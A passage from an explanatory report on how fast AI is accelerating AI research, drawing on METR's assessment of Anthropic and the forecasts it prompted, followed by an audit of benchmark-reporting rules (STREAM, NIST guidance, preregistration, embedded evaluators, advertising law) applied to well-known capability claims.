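These figures compare two slopes, so they don't depend on the index's zero point. The comparison is valid only if a one-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down, but METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

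METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

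Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

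#### The first week

The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This summary omits the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

On 6 November, Lorica (2026) gave the 1.1-to-2.9 range and the 1.4 figure in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and still considered the central finding significant. Cotra (2026) made a stronger claim in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

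Cotra starts from the fact that AI progress comes from both training compute, which contributes c to the growth rate, and better algorithms, which contribute m. To double total growth while c stays the same, m has to rise to 2m + c, which is 2.5 times its old value if c is half of m and 3 times if the two are equal. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour speedup has to be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guessed that AI now speeds up researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

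Each step magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The same formulas give a labour speed-up of 2.1 to 2.6 times if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 16 to 25 times if it is 3 times as fast. Cotra also described the earlier period as the previous twelve months, but METR's earlier period was 19 months long.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (7 November 2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph without its trend lines. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data well. This matters for forecasts because a one-off jump would not repeat every year.

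In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published on 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor updates, having already expected a result like METR's. Mowshowitz called the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, but it was METR's judgement of what would not be surprising.

The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

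All of the forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change, and used several methods to reach its new dates.

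| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

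The agreement would be stronger evidence if the five forecasts were independent, but several of the methods rely on data from the same company. The last method also discards nearly all of the model's runs, and if 1.7 is too high, it keeps the wrong ones. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

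In *Updates from METR report* on 12 November, Davidson (2026) reported becoming much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this would set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Progress had sped up without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would block any gain from extra labour. The shortage could still become a problem later.

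#### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The main sceptical reply is that Anthropic's models might have started improving faster because the company adopted reasoning training later than OpenAI. In mid-November, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had no such acceleration until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

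This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. However, METR's 80% refers to the acceleration that continues now, and its reasons for that figure are in the redacted evidence. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, since even METR's lowest estimate is above 1, but it can't show how much AI caused. The forecasts depend heavily on the cause, because a speed-up caused by AI can lead to further speed-ups, while one caused by a new training method may not.

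### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of test results have missed in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. The Humanity's Last Exam team was also slightly too optimistic about when models would pass 50% on its test.

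Models' time horizons have grown faster than METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. At the trend's rate, the best horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the 27 hours that METR reported, although METR had changed its tasks in between. In January 2026 a note for METR still defended an extrapolation that reached 167 hours in 2030, while observing that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

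These few forecasts come from people who publish their reasoning, and they weren't scored by a common rule, so they don't establish an average bias. But they show that a forecaster can be too optimistic about scores and too pessimistic about their effects. Greenblatt's eight-hour scenario for 2025 was too fast, but according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That was too low if METR's estimate of about 2 is right.

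Even a correct forecast of time horizons would not be enough to calculate how much AI speeds up research. As the January note for METR explains, that calculation also requires data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and writing code themselves. Benchmark scores can't supply this data, but screen recordings or logs from programming tools could.

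## Auditing rules and what they would catch

Researchers, standards bodies and regulators have written rules that could catch a misleading capability figure. Some cover what a developer should disclose or how to do the statistics, and others cover who runs or checks the test. Nearly all apply to the report in which a score first appears, and most are voluntary.

### The STREAM reporting standard

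*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting how a model did on benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the fuller version. According to *STREAM*, a report needs full points on every applicable criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

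The developer must say which danger a test covers, print a sample question, and state how many questions there were and how it marked the answers. It must also identify the model version, list the prompts and tools it used, and give a margin of error. For full points, it must name the score that would show the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and disclose whether it chose that score before or after running the test.

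If a developer's report includes a human baseline, it must state how many people were tested, their qualifications, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full points, it must also explain what motivated them to try hard. It must give a margin of error for their average, as it must for the model's. The developer's own report must include all of this, even if the benchmark's creators have already published it. If developers had followed such a rule for GPQA, readers could have told its four expert scores apart.

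STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for others to see its faults. The first version covers benchmarks but not uplift studies, although STREAM expects many of its criteria to suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

The best evidence on compliance comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM. It scores reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included printing a sample question and stating what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

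Results for individual tests were worse than that combined total. Even counting criteria met only partly, Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria on any test, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The reports came out before STREAM did, so these scores are a baseline and don't measure how developers responded to it. They probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

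Missing details about a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. On the version the test's makers recommend, which requires every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement that the easier format had hidden.

Google's report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. But as they acknowledge, the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had. Adding a human baseline can create an unfair comparison, which is why STREAM also requires developers to report differences between the test the humans took and the one the model took.

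### NIST's guidance and statistics

NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out nine voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks. Under the draft, evaluators should write down which ability they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or is a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising beyond what the test covers.

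That last practice, which the draft calls reporting "qualified claims", comes closest to a rule about headlines. It addresses a known problem, since NIST itself says claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measures. The International Network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), is narrower. It leaves out interpretation, the design of new tests and the evaluation of AI agents, although many recent headline claims are about agents.

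NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, offers a more precise way to calculate uncertainty. It separates a model's ability from the difficulty of each question. In a simple version, the probability p that model m answers question q correctly is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_m + b_q,

where a_m is the model's ability and b_q is how easy the question is. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with b = 0 and a 27% chance on one with b = −2. The method treats the questions as random draws from a larger population. It usually gives narrower intervals than a plain average does, but it depends on more assumptions.

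NIST tried this approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. For such a pair, an evaluator could justifiably say that one model did better on GPQA Diamond, but not that it is better at questions of that kind. The chemistry questions were also especially hard for the models, so an overall average can hide a weakness in chemistry, as it did for o1.

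The draft guide deals mainly with accuracy, and some of the comments on it asked for it to cover more than that. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily but their reliability improved only slightly.

Suppose two models each score 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance at every task. A company can assign the 30 tasks the first model fails to a person, but it can't predict where the second will fail. The second model has only a 17% chance of solving a given task five times in a row. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to run each task several times and to state whether a claim assumes that a person will check the work. An accuracy of 90% may be good enough for an assistant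 but too low for a system that works alone.

### Preregistration and independent re-runs

To preregister a test, an evaluator records the questions, settings, number of tries, comparison group and main measure before running it, then publishes the record or gives it to a trusted outsider. This makes it harder to choose the most flattering result afterwards. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will lead on about ten by luck, and either developer could publish a chart of only its wins. A list of all 20 tests, recorded in advance, would show that the chart left some out.

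In the trial with 153 biology novices, for example, readers know to trust the registered measure, which showed no benefit from AI, more than the favourable estimate from an analysis the researchers chose later.

A developer can run a test in private, see the result and then "preregister" it, so preregistration is more convincing when an outsider holds the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's voluntary testing programme, for example, keeps its data away from the models, and will start with models that process images as well as text.

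An independent re-run can reveal that a score depended on unusual settings or on a model that customers can't use, as happened with o3 on FrontierMath. But it can't fix a bad comparison or a wrong answer key. Anyone who repeated GPT-4's bar exam might have got about 298 again and converted it to a percentile using the same February chart. A wrong answer key will keep producing wrong marks until somebody audits the questions.

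### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders who re-run a test usually see only what the company's public service returns. During 2026 the leading companies gave some evaluators more access, but the terms varied.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version that METR calls "railfree", and the models' unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, a condition METR disclosed at the top of the post. This effectively gave OpenAI a veto, although there is no sign that OpenAI used it to change a finding.

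The arrangements announced that autumn gave evaluators more freedom to publish. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

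OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that outside assessments protect against blind spots. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

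A company that can redact a report but can't veto its conclusions can still remove the evidence readers need to judge them, as happened with METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Delays also matter, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the report comes out.

Evaluators can at least show readers where the public evidence has gaps. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version, and it tried to mark every place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. STREAM similarly lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report. Readers then have to trust that party, which may depend on the developer for future access.

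### The law on false advertising

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing put its accuracy at 53% on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would average 50%. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about how well its products work unless it has reliable evidence.

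The FTC can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Workado's claim was easy to check because it gave a number for a defined task, and anyone with enough texts of known origin could count the tool's mistakes.

"PhD-level" has no agreed test. OpenAI could answer a complaint about the phrase by pointing to GPQA, on which o1 outscored people with doctorates. It could also argue that the phrase is puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. It also matters where the claim appears, because a remark to journalists is harder to treat as advertising than a sentence on a sales page, and a newspaper's own headline about someone else's product generally isn't advertising.

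Regulators can still challenge a vague claim. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An AI tax adviser sold to households as "PhD-level" might face the same objection, because the claim would describe how well it does a particular job and buyers would rely on it.

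The law also gives companies an incentive to make vaguer claims. A company that replaces "98% accurate" with "expert-level" probably lowers its legal risk, even though it tells its customers less.

### Four claims, audited

The table applies these rules to four of the best-known claims, assuming that whoever first published each number had to follow them. The entries are judgements, and "partly" means that a rule would have made the fault easier to spot but might not have prevented it.

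| Claim and fault | STREAM | NIST draft | Preregistration | Independent re-run | Evaluator inside | Advertising law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam: percentile from a February chart | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| o1 mathematics: headline relied on 1,000 answers per problem | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| "PhD-level", 2024: few details about the experts | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
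| "PhD-level", 2024: lead may be sampling error | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| "PhD-level", 2025: three sciences became "any topic" | No | No | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| "Quarter of human knowledge": test makers kept questions that models failed | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| "Quarter of human knowledge": exam score became a share of knowledge | No | No | No | No | No | No |

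STREAM would have worked best on the bar exam claim. OpenAI gave no source for its percentile, and a description of the comparison group would have revealed that the group took the exam in February.

Further disclosure would have helped less with o1's mathematics score, because OpenAI had already published the results for one, 64 and 1,000 answers per problem. Its fault was basing its opening claim on the highest result. If OpenAI had registered one answer per problem as its main measure, it would have had to base that claim on 11.1 correct answers instead of 13.9.

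A margin of error on the 2024 "PhD-level" claim would have shown readers that o1's 15-question lead over the experts could be due to chance. It would not have shown how OpenAI recruited those experts or how long they had to answer. STREAM covers those details under separate criteria, and an evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have checked them.

### Rewording after publication

All the rules would miss two faults, both of which arose after the test results were published. Sam Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic, 11 months after OpenAI made a narrower claim about o1. A journalist treated deep research's 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam as a fraction of the way to surpassing human knowledge. Both statements would conflict with NIST's practice on qualified claims, but that practice is voluntary guidance for people who run evaluations.

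The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) makes the related criticism that the draft deals with communication among researchers, developers and evaluators but neglects the non-technical people who use the results. It names two insurers that already use evaluation data to price AI liability cover. An insurer given only the label "expert-level" has no error rate to use in its calculation.

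Developers can make the qualifications on their claims harder to lose, though no reporting standard could or should give them control over what newspapers print. OpenAI qualified its 2024 claim about o1 in a separate sentence, and later versions of the claim left out the caveat. A better approach may be to put the qualification in the same sentence as the number. The *International AI Safety Report* did this with the virology result, giving the task, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, alongside the 94%, so anyone who copies that sentence copies the task too.

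A minimum statement to accompany any headline figure should therefore fit into two or three sentences and contain:

- the model, the test, and the date of the result
- the score, the number of questions and the number of tries, with any tools
- who the people in the comparison were and what they scored, or the fact that nobody measured a human score
- who ran the test.

The statement should also include a margin of error whenever the claim is that one score is better than another. It should be in the past tense, because Peters and colleagues found that the public reads present-tense generalisations more broadly than most scientists do. Statements for the four audited claims could read as follows.

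| Headline claim | Minimum statement |
|---|---|
| "Top 10% of test takers" | In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. The score beat about 90% of candidates on a February chart and 68% on a July one. |
| "Among the top 500 students" | In 2024 OpenAI tested o1 on a 15-problem school mathematics exam. It averaged 11.1 correct answers with one try per problem, and 13.9 when a scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. Students submit one answer per problem. |
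| "Exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" | In 2024 OpenAI's o1 got 77% of 198 multiple-choice science questions right with one try at each. PhD-holders recruited by OpenAI, which did not say how many there were, averaged 70%. OpenAI ran both tests, and the gap could be due to chance. |
| "More than a quarter of the way" | In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its deep research agent, which can search the web, had answered 26.6% of about 3,000 specialist exam questions correctly. The exam's makers had kept only questions that earlier models failed. Nobody had measured a human score. |

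These statements are too long for a headline but would fit in the first paragraph of an article. Nobody has tested whether they would reduce misreading, and a writer in a hurry can still cut them. Even then, editors, officials and readers would have something specific to look for, and providing the statements would take developers almost no extra work because they already have the information.

### Objections

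Other rules cost more. Running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, multiplies the computing bill by about five. Human baselines are also expensive. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. A leading AI company can easily afford that for an important safety test, but a university group with ten benchmarks may not be able to. STREAM therefore doesn't require a human baseline. Most of its other criteria take only a few sentences to meet, because the evaluator already knows the answers.

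Confidentiality is a stronger objection in biology than in mathematics. A full account of a weapons-related test could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data. STREAM allows developers to black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, and Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single question keeps many of the benefits of a private test. Neither risk justifies withholding the number of questions, the margin of error or the qualifications of the people in the comparison.

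Strict rules might also push developers towards tests that are easy to document. A multiple-choice exam has a clear answer key, hundreds of questions and a simple formula for the standard error. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work had 11 tasks and relied on Epoch's judgement. It would look weaker on a checklist, although it is better evidence about whether a model could do the job. According to Smith, NIST's draft notes that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers and are less effective for subjective work or work that involves people.

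*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to who builds the tests. Academics are rewarded for citations and companies for showing that their latest product is better, so neither has much reason to build a narrow test for a particular use. The paper proposes a separate profession, "model metrology", whose members would turn users' requirements into tests.

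Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. A high score on a general benchmark would not have predicted that mistake, but a test built from the airline's list of discounts could have caught it. Companies could also use such tests to support product claims that are specific enough for advertising law to apply.

The last objection is that secrecy doesn't keep tests useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on hidden questions alone, because the private benchmarks in their study were about as saturated as the public ones. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, a random four would include none of those 29 about 6% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been in that group, that count alone would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

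The 29 also depends on how the researchers defined saturation. Their index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. In calculating the standard error, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. A test with 1,000 questions therefore counts as if it had about 32. If the first model scores 92% on it and the fifth 88%, S is about 0.75, which they class as high saturation. By the ordinary formula the gap is three standard errors, which is enough to tell the two models apart.

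When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many have stopped being useful.

Private tests are still worthwhile because they prevent contamination, which is a different problem from saturation. Once several models have really learned to do a task, a private test can no longer rank them, but its scores still correctly show that they can do it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide at the design stage when they will revise or retire a test.
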